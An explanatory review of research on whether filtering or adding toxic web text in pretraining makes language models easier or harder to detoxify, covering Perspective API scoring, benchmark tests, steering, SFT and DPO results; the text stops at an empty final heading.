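# Does toxic text in pretraining make language models easier or harder to make safe?

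## What is toxic text, and what would count as a safer model?

Large language models learn to write by predicting text, most of which comes from the public web, and some of that text is abusive. Researchers call language "toxic" if it is rude, insulting, threatening or hateful, and a model that learns from such language can produce it. Harmful text is a wider category that includes fraud guides, medical misinformation and encouragement to self-harm, much of it politely worded.

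A developer who finds toxic text in a training corpus can leave it there, remove it, or keep it but change how it is presented to the model. Removal is common. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) describes a toxicity filter as the usual last step of cleaning, after filters for quality and duplicates. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) reports setting aside 2.9 million documents for toxicity and keeping 372 million in its Portuguese corpus. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) instead changed how the material was presented. They scattered a special warning marker through unsafe passages and had another model rewrite harmful pages. For example, a page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.

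Removing toxic text from the training data gives a model less abuse to imitate, but also fewer examples from which to learn what abuse looks like. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, found that filtering made models less toxic but also worse at recognising toxicity. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argued that including some toxic text makes it easier to reduce a model's toxicity afterwards. Whether a developer should include it depends partly on what "safer" means, and not all the experiments use the same definition.

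### Pretraining and post-training

Pretraining is the first and by far the longest stage of training. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training then adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. This procedure doesn't label text as good or bad. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text a user supplies in the same manner, whether it is a polite letter or a forum quarrel.

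Post-training is the later, much shorter training that turns a base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect example requests with good answers and train the model to predict those answers. For safety, they include harmful requests paired with refusals. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), developers supply two answers to the same request and mark which one people prefer. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, while a penalty limits how far the model changes from its starting point.

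Pretraining uses far more text than fine-tuning. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model on 500 billion tokens, then fine-tuned it on 300,000 short conversations. They worry that values taught only in fine-tuning form a thin layer over habits the model learned in pretraining. If so, the pretraining data matters even for a model that behaves well at release.

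### Scoring toxicity

Most of the experiments define toxic text by its score from Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, launched in 2017. The service scores a short text from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defines a comment as toxic if its rudeness or lack of respect would probably drive others out of the conversation, and it trained the classifier on online comments that people had rated. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) counted a text as toxic if it scored at least 0.5. Other cut-offs are equally legitimate. Jigsaw's documentation recommends anything from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the purpose, and Longpre and colleagues tried five cut-offs.

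The score measures how confident the classifier is that a text is toxic, not how toxic the text is. As Welbl, Glaese and colleagues point out in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), text that scores 0.7 need not be more toxic than text that scores 0.5. The classifier also over-flags African-American English and harmless sentences that name a minority, and it misses hateful text that contains no swearwords. It makes these errors because it relies on surface cues and has no information about who is speaking to whom.

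Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service and described further problems. Jigsaw retrained the classifier without announcing each change. When other researchers rescored one standard set of texts with a later version, the number rated toxic fell by 49%. Jigsaw also normalised the scores against a collection that was half toxic, unlike any real corpus. If the scores are taken at face value as probabilities, a text scoring 0.9 would have a 90% chance of being toxic in that collection, but only about a 22% chance in a corpus where 3% of texts are toxic. The scores may be more accurate on real texts than this calculation suggests, since Gehman and colleagues judged 100 web documents themselves and reported 88% agreement with the scores.

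Retraining Perspective does little harm when a team scores all the models it is comparing at once, though it makes scores from different years hard to compare. Using Perspective both to clean the corpus and to grade the finished model is a worse problem, because any kind of toxicity it misses stays in the training data and then goes uncounted in the output. Welbl and colleagues checked the scores against human ratings and found that the two broadly moved together across methods, but that raters often disagreed with the high scores that remained after strong detoxification. Large differences in score therefore deserve more trust than small ones near zero. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day of service.

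Estimates of how common toxic text is depend heavily on how it is measured. Gehman and colleagues found that 4.3% of the documents used to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, scored 0.5 or more for toxicity, compared with 2.1% in an open imitation of the same corpus. For C4, a widely used collection of cleaned web pages, Welbl and colleagues give 0.6%. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to label three million pages by a wider definition, which includes pornography, misinformation and illegal activity. It reports 2.1% for C4, 3.9% for FineWeb (a newer web corpus) and 4.1% for Common Crawl, the raw archive from which the other two derive. Hate and violence made up only 0.2% to 0.3% of pages in each. The highest and most recent figure comes from Minder and colleagues, who used another classifier and classed 5.5% of the tokens in their corpus as harmful.

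### Two standard tests

Gehman and colleagues released RealToxicityPrompts with their paper to measure how toxic a model's writing is. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of the Perspective scale, and cut each sentence in half. The model continues each opening half 25 times, and Perspective scores the continuations. A common result is the share of openings that lead to at least one toxic continuation out of 25. For GPT-2, this was 88% for toxic openings and 48% for harmless ones.

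The second number counts the worst of many attempts, so it is much higher than the chance that a single continuation is toxic. If every harmless opening carried the same risk, 48% would correspond to fewer than 3 toxic continuations in 100. The original test also stops after 20 tokens, and Welbl and colleagues noticed that cutting off an innocent word partway through can leave a rude one at the end.

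*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) focuses on hatred expressed in polite language. It contains 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, about half toxic and half benign, all written by the language model GPT-3. About 98% contain no slur or swearword. One toxic example is the claim that a group was bred to be good at sports. Classifiers wrongly flag the benign example "child abuse is wrong, racism is wrong, sexism is wrong".

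Researchers use ToxiGen for two purposes, and readers have to check which one applies. One is to test whether a model can recognise toxicity, by having it sort statements into toxic and benign. The other is to prompt the model with statements to continue, as with RealToxicityPrompts. Li and colleagues do both, and score the continuations with Perspective. Perspective is a slightly awkward choice for this because it tends to miss toxicity in continuations that are as veiled as ToxiGen's statements.

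### Measurements inside the model

Some of the arguments concern activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer inside a model produces as the model processes text. Each list can be pictured as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. If toxic texts tend to land on one side of that space and benign texts on the other, the direction from benign to toxic represents toxicity.

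A linear probe is a simple classifier that looks for such a direction. Given an activation *x*, it computes *w·x + b* and classifies the text as toxic when the result is above zero. Training sets the weights *w*, which give the direction, and the offset *b*. Li and colleagues collected activations for 8,960 ToxiGen statements with human labels, trained a separate probe on each small component of their model using four fifths of the statements, and tested it on the rest. High accuracy shows that toxicity is easy to detect from that component's activations, but not that the model uses this information when it generates text.

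The direction also offers a means of control. In steering, researchers shift the activations away from toxicity while the model generates text. Push too hard and the writing falls apart, so they need a measure of the damage, and the usual one is cross-entropy loss on ordinary text:

loss = −(1/*T*) × Σ log *p*(token *t* | all earlier tokens)

Here *T* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A lower loss is better. Li and colleagues' model with no added toxic text had a loss of 2.60. With natural logarithms, this means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 or 14 equally likely tokens. Their strongest steering raised the loss to 2.88, which corresponds to about 18 tokens. A detoxification method that lowers toxicity but steeply raises the loss has also reduced the model's general ability.

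### Four outcomes that "safer" can mean

The most direct outcome is the base model's toxicity, meaning how often it writes something toxic straight after pretraining. The corpus has its clearest effect on this outcome, but it matters least to ordinary users because they rarely use a base model.

A model's ability to identify toxic text is separate from its tendency to generate it. The distinction matters because a content moderator needs a model that recognises abuse, whether or not the model would write any. Longpre and colleagues tested the two separately. Before testing identification, they gave each pretrained model the same further training on labelled examples, so the results reflect how well pretraining prepared the model for the task rather than what it could do without that further training.

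Another outcome is how toxic the model is after post-training with SFT, DPO, steering or a simple instruction to be respectful. The claim that toxic data can be useful is mostly about this outcome. A base model might be more toxic than another and still end up less toxic, provided that its toxicity is easier to suppress.

A safer model also has to keep behaving well under attack and after further training. People attack models with prompts designed to get round their training, and the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests the model complies with. For most attacks, Minder and colleagues count a success if any one of five answers is harmful, which gives higher rates than a single try would. Benign fine-tuning, which is further training on harmless material, can also wear away earlier safety training. Maini and colleagues found attack success rates near zero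 for all the models they compared right after safety training. When they then trained the models on school mathematics, the rate rose sharply for the conventionally pretrained model but barely moved for the one with safety measures in its pretraining. Complying with harmful requests is also a different failing from using foul language, so results about one do not necessarily apply to the other.

An example with made-up numbers shows how much the outcomes can differ. Suppose a developer pretrains one model on a corpus and another on a copy cleaned by a toxicity filter, then gives both the same post-training.

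| Measurement | Unfiltered model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model: toxic continuations per 100 harmless openings | 12 | 4 |
| Identification: statements sorted correctly per 100 | 84 | 75 |
| After post-training: toxic continuations per 100 harmless openings | 1 | 2 |
| After further training on mathematics: harmful requests granted per 100 | 25 | 14 |

Before post-training, the filtered model produced fewer toxic continuations than the unfiltered one but was worse at spotting veiled insults, perhaps because its training data contained so few. After post-training, the unfiltered model produced fewer toxic continuations. When both models were then trained on mathematics, the filtered model's safety degraded less. A company that offers only a chatbot nobody else can retrain might reasonably choose the unfiltered model, while one that publishes its model for others to fine-tune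 has more reason to choose the filtered one.

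## What changes when toxic text is filtered out?

Real filters have the same two immediate effects as the filter in the made-up example. The model writes less toxic text, and it is worse at recognizing toxicity. Researchers measured these effects between 2020 and 2023 in models with at most 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. None of these models had gone through the post-training that turns a model into an assistant.

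### Early experiments with cleaner text

The way to test cleaner data that takes the least compute is to train an existing model further on it. Gehman and colleagues trained copies of GPT-2 further on about 150,000 web documents, using only non-toxic documents for one copy and only toxic ones for another. The original GPT-2 produced a toxic continuation for 48% of harmless openings, compared with 23% for the copy trained on non-toxic documents and 77% for the copy trained on toxic ones. When the openings were themselves toxic, even the copy trained on non-toxic documents produced a toxic continuation for 59% of them. Gehman and colleagues wondered whether a model can ever fully lose the effects of the toxic text it was trained on.

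A model pretrained from scratch on filtered text produces toxic text less often. Welbl and colleagues trained one model of 1.4 billion parameters on unfiltered C4, and three more on copies without the documents that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 for toxicity on Perspective. These filters are severe, and the strictest kept only 22% of the documents. The share of non-toxic prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation fell from 44% without filtering to 28%, 20% and 17% as the filter tightened. For toxic prompts, it fell from 87% to 63%, 56% and 41%.

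The mildest of the three filters made the model much worse at predicting toxic text but barely affected its prediction of clean text. Loss rose from 2.30 to 2.33 on the least toxic test documents, and from 2.62 to 3.16 on documents with toxicity scores of 0.5 or more. The second increase is equivalent to choosing among roughly 24 equally likely tokens instead of 14. The strictest filter did broader damage. That model predicted C4 text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size, and its accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage dropped from 50% to 35%. But the filter had also removed 78% of the training documents, most of them harmless, so the missing toxic text may not be the cause.

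In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) removed far less text. They wrote "trigger phrases" that stated the views they wanted to keep out, such as a white supremacist slogan. They appended each phrase to the opening of every document and used a model trained on the unfiltered corpus to compute log *p*(trigger | document). If a hateful sentence is a likely continuation of a document, the document probably expresses similar views. Filtering with these scores and a list of banned words removed 3.7% of the corpus, and models trained on the rest wrote less toxic text than models trained on the full corpus.

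Models trained on filtered text also did slightly worse on two standard tests of language modelling. Ngo and colleagues suspected that the tests were partly to blame, since 2.3% of the examples in one of them contained words from the banned list, but their own check counts against this. They compared a smaller model trained on unfiltered text with one trained on text filtered by the word list alone, and the second was about 10% more uncertain on that test with or without those examples.

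### The trade-off between generation and identification

Longpre and colleagues measured both toxic generation and toxicity identification, and their results shaped the later dispute. They pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters, some to study the age of the data and the mix of sources. For toxicity they used two corpora, C4 and the Pile, which combines 22 sources, including books, computer code and court opinions. They removed every document that scored above one of their five Perspective cut-offs, which ran from 0.95 down to 0.3, and pretrained a model on the rest.

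Two other filters served as comparisons. One removed any document containing a word from a public list of obscenities. The makers of C4 had used the same list, but Longpre and colleagues started from a copy of C4 to which it had not yet been applied. The other, an inverse filter, removed the least toxic documents, those scoring below 0.06. This increased the share of toxic text in the corpus without adding any.

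They measured generation by having each base model continue the RealToxicityPrompts openings and a set of prompts about gender, race and religion, then scoring the results with Perspective. They measured identification by how often each fine-tuned model ranked a random toxic text above a random benign one. Guessing would score 50 and a perfect model 100. The table gives the average change from the model trained on unfiltered C4, as a percentage of that model's scores.

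| Filter applied to C4 | Data kept | Toxic generation | Toxicity identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse (drops scores below 0.06) | 92.2% | +15.6% | +1.4% |
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Drops scores above 0.95 | 97.7% | 0.0% | −0.7% |
| Drops scores above 0.9 | 94.9% | −9.0% | −0.9% |
| Drops scores above 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
| Drops scores above 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| Drops scores above 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% |
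| Word list | 78.6% | −25.6% | −1.8% |

Each tightening of the filter made the model slightly worse at identifying toxic text, and the same was true on the Pile. The reduction in toxic generation was much larger. With the strictest filter, the share of harmless openings that led to at least one toxic continuation fell from 41.8% to 19.8%. If every opening carried the same risk, that would be a fall from about two toxic continuations in 100 to about one. The word list removed nearly as much text as the 0.5 cut-off and harmed identification as much, but reduced toxic generation less.

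The loss in identification varied widely around the average. Under the strictest filter, the score on ToxiGen's politely worded hatred barely moved, from 91.1 to 90.2. On the fourth round of DynaHate, a collection of hateful and harmless text written to fool classifiers, it fell from 84.2 to 75.6, a loss of a quarter of the model's margin over guessing. ToxiGen's score may have held up because the dataset is large. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned on 1.28 million examples per task, enough to show the model every ToxiGen statement at least four times, and that much fine-tuning could make up for gaps in pretraining. The filter may also have left plenty of polite hatred in the corpus, since Perspective tends to miss it.

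### How solid is the loss in identification?

Pretraining is expensive, and Longpre and colleagues ran each experiment once. Their appendix gives some idea of the noise, because it contains two sets of scores for the unfiltered C4 model and doesn't explain the difference. On one collection of social stereotypes the model scores 91.2 in one set and 93.1 in the other, but the averages over all four identification tests differ by only about 0.1 points. A gap of one or two points on a single test therefore means little. The averages are more trustworthy, especially as they fall steadily on both corpora.

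The 8.6-point drop on DynaHate after filtering C4 is too big to dismiss in this way. On the Pile, however, the strictest filter also kept about 60% of the data, and the score fell by only 2.8 points. The larger drop could be peculiar to C4 or to a single training run.

Testing models after fine-tuning is informative for anyone building a content moderation tool, because they would fine-tune their model too. It is less informative about whether an assistant would notice that its own draft is offensive. Welbl and colleagues also ran a test in which they left their models unchanged and trained only a linear probe. The probe's F1 score, which combines the share of toxic texts it catches with the share of its flags that are correct, was 0.78 for the unfiltered model and 0.73 for the model with the strictest filter. So the loss also appears without fine-tuning, and it is again modest.

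Filtering also makes the corpus smaller, which could affect the results, but the kind of text removed seems to matter more than the amount. Longpre and colleagues list the same number of training steps for all their large models, so the filtered ones probably processed as much text as the others, drawn from a smaller pool. They did not train a model on a random cut of the same size, which would have been the cleanest control, but they did remove whole sources from the Pile. Removing code and mathematics left 80.9% of the data and changed toxicity identification by +0.2%, while the toxicity filter at 0.5 left 80.7% and changed it by −1.6%. A model can easily do without code when the task is spotting insults. But removing the Books sources, which made up only 7% of the Pile and were unusually toxic, lowered both identification (by 1.3%) and toxic generation (by 6.2%).

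The effect on general ability is less clear. Filtering C4 at 0.3 lowered average performance on question answering by 2.7%, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller corpus may be responsible. But a smaller corpus doesn't always hurt. The inverse toxicity filter raised the same average by 1.7%, and a quality filter raised it slightly even after removing more than half the data. Toxic documents in C4 also tend to be long and fairly well written, so a toxicity filter may remove useful prose.

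A cut-off from one study can't simply be reused in another. A cut-off of 0.5 removed 24% of the data from Longpre and colleagues' copy of C4, but Welbl and colleagues found that only 0.6% of C4 documents scored 0.5 or higher. Welbl and colleagues used a copy that had already been filtered with the word list, which accounts for part of the difference. Changes to Perspective between the two studies could account for some of the rest.

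### Filtering for quality can raise toxicity

Most developers also filter for quality. Longpre and colleagues tested this with the classifier Google built for its PaLM and GLaM models, which gives higher scores to pages that resemble Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. At all four cut-offs they tried, models trained on the filtered text answered questions better on average but, to the researchers' surprise, also wrote 7% to 11% more toxic text.

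Books scored high for quality but were also the most toxic source in the Pile. Gehman and colleagues had already found that GPT-1, an early OpenAI model pretrained on books, produced toxic continuations for 60% of harmless openings, compared with 48% for GPT-2.

A quality filter can increase the share of toxic text in a dataset. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, built two such filters and ran them on Common Crawl sentences that mention a named person. The filter modelled on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences but about 90% of those that toxicity filters had flagged. The filter modelled on pages that Reddit users had recommended kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones.

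This can't be the whole explanation, because Longpre and colleagues also tried the reverse, removing the documents with the best quality scores, and toxic generation rose by 9.7%. The unfiltered model they used for comparison may have happened to score low. If the quality-filtered models are compared with the other set of scores for unfiltered C4, the rise shrinks to between 3% and 6%. The safer conclusion is that filtering for quality doesn't replace filtering for toxicity and may work against it.

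### Whose text the filters remove

Toxicity filters also discard harmless text, and they discard more of it from some groups than from others. Gehman and colleagues warned in 2020 that filtering with Perspective could remove writing by African American authors and leave models worse at handling it.

Welbl and colleagues found this kind of damage when they measured their filtered models' loss on text about and by different groups. Their unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well. Filtering raised the loss for both, but more for the women. Among ethnic groups, filtering raised the loss most on sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted better than sentences about European Americans. The unfiltered model already had a high loss on tweets in African-American English, since only 0.07% of C4 documents are in that dialect,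 and filtering widened the gap in loss between those tweets and tweets in white-aligned English.

The same bias distorts the scoring of the finished model. Of the texts from the model with the strictest filter that Perspective rated above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay", which helps explain why human raters disagreed with so many of Perspective's high scores.

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak et al., 2021) traced the problem to the labelled data used to train toxicity classifiers. Annotators often mislabel African-American English as toxic. Many toxic comments also attack minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear more often in toxic examples. A classifier trained on this data associates the dialect and the identity words with toxicity, and a model detoxified using that classifier learns to avoid them.

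Xu and colleagues tested four ways of detoxifying GPT-2. They usually measured damage by perplexity, which expresses the model's loss as a number of equally likely tokens. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, but by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority identity. When they increased the strength of another method, the gap between dialects grew. Perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on white-aligned English without detoxification, and nearly 400 times as high at the strongest setting. This study used only an already pretrained model, so the direct evidence on filtering a pretraining corpus comes from Welbl and colleagues. Wang and colleagues nevertheless cite both studies as evidence about filtering training data.

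In more recent work, Stranisci and Hardmeier found that C4's word list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women in their sample and 2.3% of the mentions of Western men. Perspective, with a cut-off of 0.8, removed 0.13% of the mentions of women and 0.11% of those of men, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the filter. The gap also partly reflects pornography, since the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed was pornographic actor.

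*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined sentences that at least one of four pretraining filters had flagged. C4's word list flagged 61% of these sentences about women and 47% of those about men. It flagged 77% of those about transgender people and 49% of those about cisgender people. A list of slurs showed a small difference in the opposite direction, flagging 3.5% and 5.7% respectively. These rates cover only sentences that a filter had already flagged, so they don't measure how often a filter would remove an ordinary sentence about a woman.

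Two students read 500 sentences for the same study and would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters had flagged. The sample deliberately included many cases on which automatic systems disagreed, which probably raised the figure. But Ngo and colleagues found something similar in 2021 with a very different filter. Their eleven readers judged 83% of the documents proposed for removal to be harmless, another 6% to be discussing or opposing hatred, and 9% to be harmful. Most of what a toxicity filter discards may therefore not be toxic. If so, some of the drawbacks of filtering come from misclassification, and a better classifier could avoid them.

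Developers could also remove less text around each toxic passage. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered out medical knowledge. Removing individual tokens reduced that knowledge as much as removing whole documents, with less damage to other abilities. Toxicity may be harder to locate token by token than medical knowledge, since many insults contain no offensive word.

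### Filtering combined with later control

Longpre and colleagues concluded from this trade-off that developers should use pretraining to preserve a model's ability to recognise toxicity, since they can curb toxic output later with instruction tuning or steering. This was a reasonable guess, but their experiment didn't test it. They measured toxic generation only in base models and never tried to detoxify the filtered and unfiltered versions to see which ended up safer.

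Earlier results from Welbl and colleagues include a partial test. They controlled their models in two ways. One was a steering method called PPLM, guided by a linear probe for toxicity. The other left the model unchanged, generated up to four drafts, and used a separate classifier to pick one with a low toxicity score. The table gives the share of openings that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25.

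| Control applied | Harmless openings, unfiltered model | Harmless openings, strictest filter | Toxic openings, unfiltered model | Toxic openings, strictest filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 17% | 87% | 41% |
| Steering | 25% | 9% | 76% | 37% |
| Choosing among drafts | 5% | 1% | 31% | 8% |

The filtered model ended up less toxic in every comparison. Steering cut toxicity after harmless openings by a little under half in both models, so there is no sign here that filtering made the model harder to steer. But choosing among drafts from the unfiltered model reduced toxicity more than the strictest filter did alone, without discarding 78% of the corpus. That fits Longpre and colleagues' view that developers have better tools than filtering for reducing toxic output.

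Neither control resembles the SFT and DPO that developers now use. Later studies applied those methods to models pretrained only on safe text. Even the unfiltered C4 in this comparison contained very little toxic text, so the test compared a small amount with almost none. Li and colleagues instead added toxic text, which made their base models more toxic but their steered models less toxic.

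## What happens when toxic text is added on purpose?

Li and colleagues kept all the clean text and added measured amounts of toxic text to it, so that the corpus would not shrink. They then applied the same detoxification methods to the resulting models and measured how much toxicity remained.

### The training runs

Li and colleagues trained every model on the same set of about 20 billion tokens from C4 and varied how much toxic text they added. That text came from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum with few limits on what people post. It made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the mixture, so the total ranged from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens. At 10%, the mixture contained roughly 2 billion tokens of 4chan text.

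They used the design of Olmo-1B, a small open model with about a billion parameters, and trained two models on each mixture, with different random seeds. Each of the twelve models took less than 12 hours to train on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

The test of toxic generation used 3,000 prompts each from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. The models continued the prompts, and Perspective scored the continuations. Results run from 0 to 100, but the paper doesn't specify whether they are average scores or the share of continuations above some cut-off. They can therefore be compared with each other but not with the percentages from earlier experiments.

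Before any treatment, adding 4chan text made the models more toxic, as most people would expect. The model trained without 4chan text scored 41.40 on ToxiGen and 31.15 on RealToxicityPrompts, while the model trained with 10% scored 49.50 and 46.08. Toxicity on ToxiGen kept rising until 4chan made up 20% of the corpus.

Adding toxic text also improved toxicity identification. Li and colleagues gave each base model four worked examples and asked it whether a ToxiGen statement was toxic. The more 4chan text a model's pretraining data contained, the more often its answers matched those of the human annotators. This is consistent with what Longpre and colleagues found when they removed toxic text, and here the models had no further training on labelled examples.

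### How inference-time intervention works

The main treatment was a kind of steering called inference-time intervention. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Inference-Time Intervention* to make models more truthful. They had noticed that a probe on the activations of Meta's LLaMA-7B could tell true answers from false ones about 40 percentage points more often than the model gave true answers. If the information is already in the activations, pushing them in the "true" direction might bring it out in the answers. This raised the truthfulness score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA tuned to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1% on a test built around common misconceptions.

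The method acts on attention heads. These are components that gather information from earlier tokens and add it to the model's running representation of the current one. The model that Li and colleagues trained has 24 layers with 16 heads each, or 384 in all. To steer it away from toxicity, researchers go through these steps:

1. They run labelled toxic and benign statements through the model and record the output of every head at the last token.
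2. They train and test a linear probe for each head.
3. They rank the heads by the accuracy of their probes and keep only the best. Li and colleagues kept 30, about 8% of the total.
4. For each of these heads, they find a direction that separates benign from toxic statements and calculate how widely the head's activations spread along it.
5. While the model writes, they shift the output of each chosen head in the benign direction, and they do this again for every new token.

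The shift in the last step has a simple formula:

steered output = original output + *α* × *σ* × *θ*

Here *θ* is the direction, scaled to length 1, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it. Li and colleagues chose the strength *α*, trying 4 (weak), 8 (medium) and 12 (strong).

The shift doesn't change the trained model itself, so a developer can adjust its strength at any time. Leaving most heads unshifted limits the damage to the model's writing. There is no theory of how strong the shift should be, and Li, Patel and colleagues recommend setting it by trial and error, depending on how much usefulness the developer is willing to give up.

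The *σ* in the formula makes it harder to compare two models at the same strength, because a strength of 8 means eight of each model's own standard deviations. If toxic and benign statements lie further apart in one model than in the other, the first model's activations will probably spread more widely along that direction, and the same strength will push them further.

### Prompting and steering

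Li and colleagues also tried putting a short instruction before each prompt, telling the model to be respectful and unbiased and to avoid toxic content. The table shows their results for the model trained with no 4chan data and the model trained with 10%. Lower is better in every column, and the loss is on ordinary web text.

| Treatment | ToxiGen, 0% 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 0% | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% | Loss, 0% | Loss, 10% |
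|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The model trained with 4chan data starts out more toxic than the clean model but ends up less toxic under every treatment. The instruction barely changed the clean model's score on RealToxicityPrompts, but it cut the 4chan model's score by almost half. Both models then had a loss of 2.62, so the 4chan model's lower toxicity did not come with a higher loss. These base models had not been trained to follow instructions, so the instruction probably worked as a clue to what kind of text should come next. A model trained on both web pages and 4chan may be better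 able to use that clue.

Weak steering cut toxicity on ToxiGen by 67% in the model trained with 4chan data, but by only 12% in the model trained on clean data. On RealToxicityPrompts, the cuts were 56% and 20%. The 4chan model's loss was only 0.02 higher than the clean model's.

### The comparison at equal cost

The comparison gets less fair at higher strengths. Medium steering raised the clean model's loss by 0.12 and the 4chan model's by 0.23. Strong steering raised them by 0.28 and 0.61. The 4chan model's loss rose about twice as much at each setting, as one would expect if the same setting steered it more strongly. Its lowest scores also come with badly damaged writing. Under strong steering its loss reached 3.23, which is equivalent to choosing among about 25 equally likely tokens, up from about 14 before steering.

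It is fairer to compare settings with similar loss. Strong steering of the clean model gives a loss of 2.88, and medium steering of the model trained with 4chan data gives 2.85. At these settings, the model trained with 4chan data is still much less toxic on ToxiGen, scoring 8.19 against 19.82. Its advantage disappears on RealToxicityPrompts, where it scores 14.28 against 13.33.

Joining the measured points with straight lines gives a rough idea of how the two models compare at other levels of loss.

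| Loss after steering | ToxiGen, 0% 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 0% | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.65 | 34.5 | 16.3 | 23.8 | 20.1 |
| 2.72 | 28.3 | 13.4 | 20.4 | 18.1 |
| 2.85 | 21.4 | 8.2 | 14.7 | 14.3 |
| 2.88 | 19.8 | 7.8 | 13.3 | 13.7 |

On ToxiGen the lead is large throughout, but on RealToxicityPrompts it shrinks from nearly 4 points to nothing as the steering gets stronger. The model trained with 4chan data started from a slightly higher loss, so one could argue that the fair comparison is how much each model's loss rises from its own starting point. By that measure, the two models tie on RealToxicityPrompts at the clean model's strongest setting.

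The source of the steering directions may explain the difference between the two tests. Li and colleagues trained their probes for individual heads on ToxiGen statements and appear to have used the same probes for steering. If so, both models were steered along directions learned from ToxiGen, and RealToxicityPrompts is the better guide to how well the method works on other text. The ToxiGen results may then overstate what a developer would gain in practice. But this is a guess, and the probes can't be the full explanation, because the instruction used no probes and still worked better on the model trained with 4chan data.

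### Fine-tuning and preference training

Few developers rely on steering, so the results for SFT and DPO matter more in practice. For SFT, Li and colleagues used general collections of instructions and answers, including computer code and questions from the web. For DPO, they used UltraFeedback, a general dataset of preferences between answers. None of this data was designed to reduce toxicity. They report results for every mixture except the one with 25% 4chan.

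| 4chan in the corpus | SFT: ToxiGen | SFT: RealToxicityPrompts | SFT: loss | DPO: ToxiGen | DPO: RealToxicityPrompts | DPO: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.27 | 28.00 | 2.68 | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 |
| 5% | 38.40 | 26.21 | 2.69 | 33.91 | 19.85 | 2.70 |
| 10% | 37.62 | 25.78 | 2.71 | 27.45 | 13.02 | 2.73 |
| 15% | 37.45 | 25.81 | 2.73 | 26.88 | 13.19 | 2.74 |
| 20% | 38.20 | 26.39 | 2.75 | 29.34 | 15.97 | 2.75 |

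After SFT, the model with 10% 4chan data narrowly beat the clean one, by less than 2 points on ToxiGen (37.62 against 39.27) and about 2 on RealToxicityPrompts, though its loss was slightly higher. Before SFT, it had trailed by 8 points on ToxiGen and 15 on RealToxicityPrompts, so ordinary fine-tuning was enough to close both gaps.

DPO gives the most impressive results in the study. The model trained with 10% 4chan data scored 27.45 on ToxiGen, against 38.86 for the clean model (lower is better), and less than half the clean model's score on RealToxicityPrompts. Their losses differed by only 0.02. The model with 5% 4chan data beat the clean one on both tests and also had a lower loss, so a trade-off between toxicity and loss can't explain its better scores.

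These numbers are also the most puzzling. DPO barely changed the clean model's ToxiGen score, which was 39.27 after SFT and 38.86 after DPO, and on RealToxicityPrompts the model was slightly more toxic after DPO than after SFT. It is unclear why a general set of preferences had so little effect on this model and such a large effect on one that differs only in having been trained on some 4chan text. Perhaps the preferences in UltraFeedback count against text that sounds like a forum quarrel, and only a model that often writes that way has much to unlearn. That would explain why the model trained on 4chan improved more, but not why it ended up less toxic than the clean one. This is the part of the study most worth repeating, because the result is hard to explain and the table gives no error margins for these runs either.

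### How much toxic text is best?

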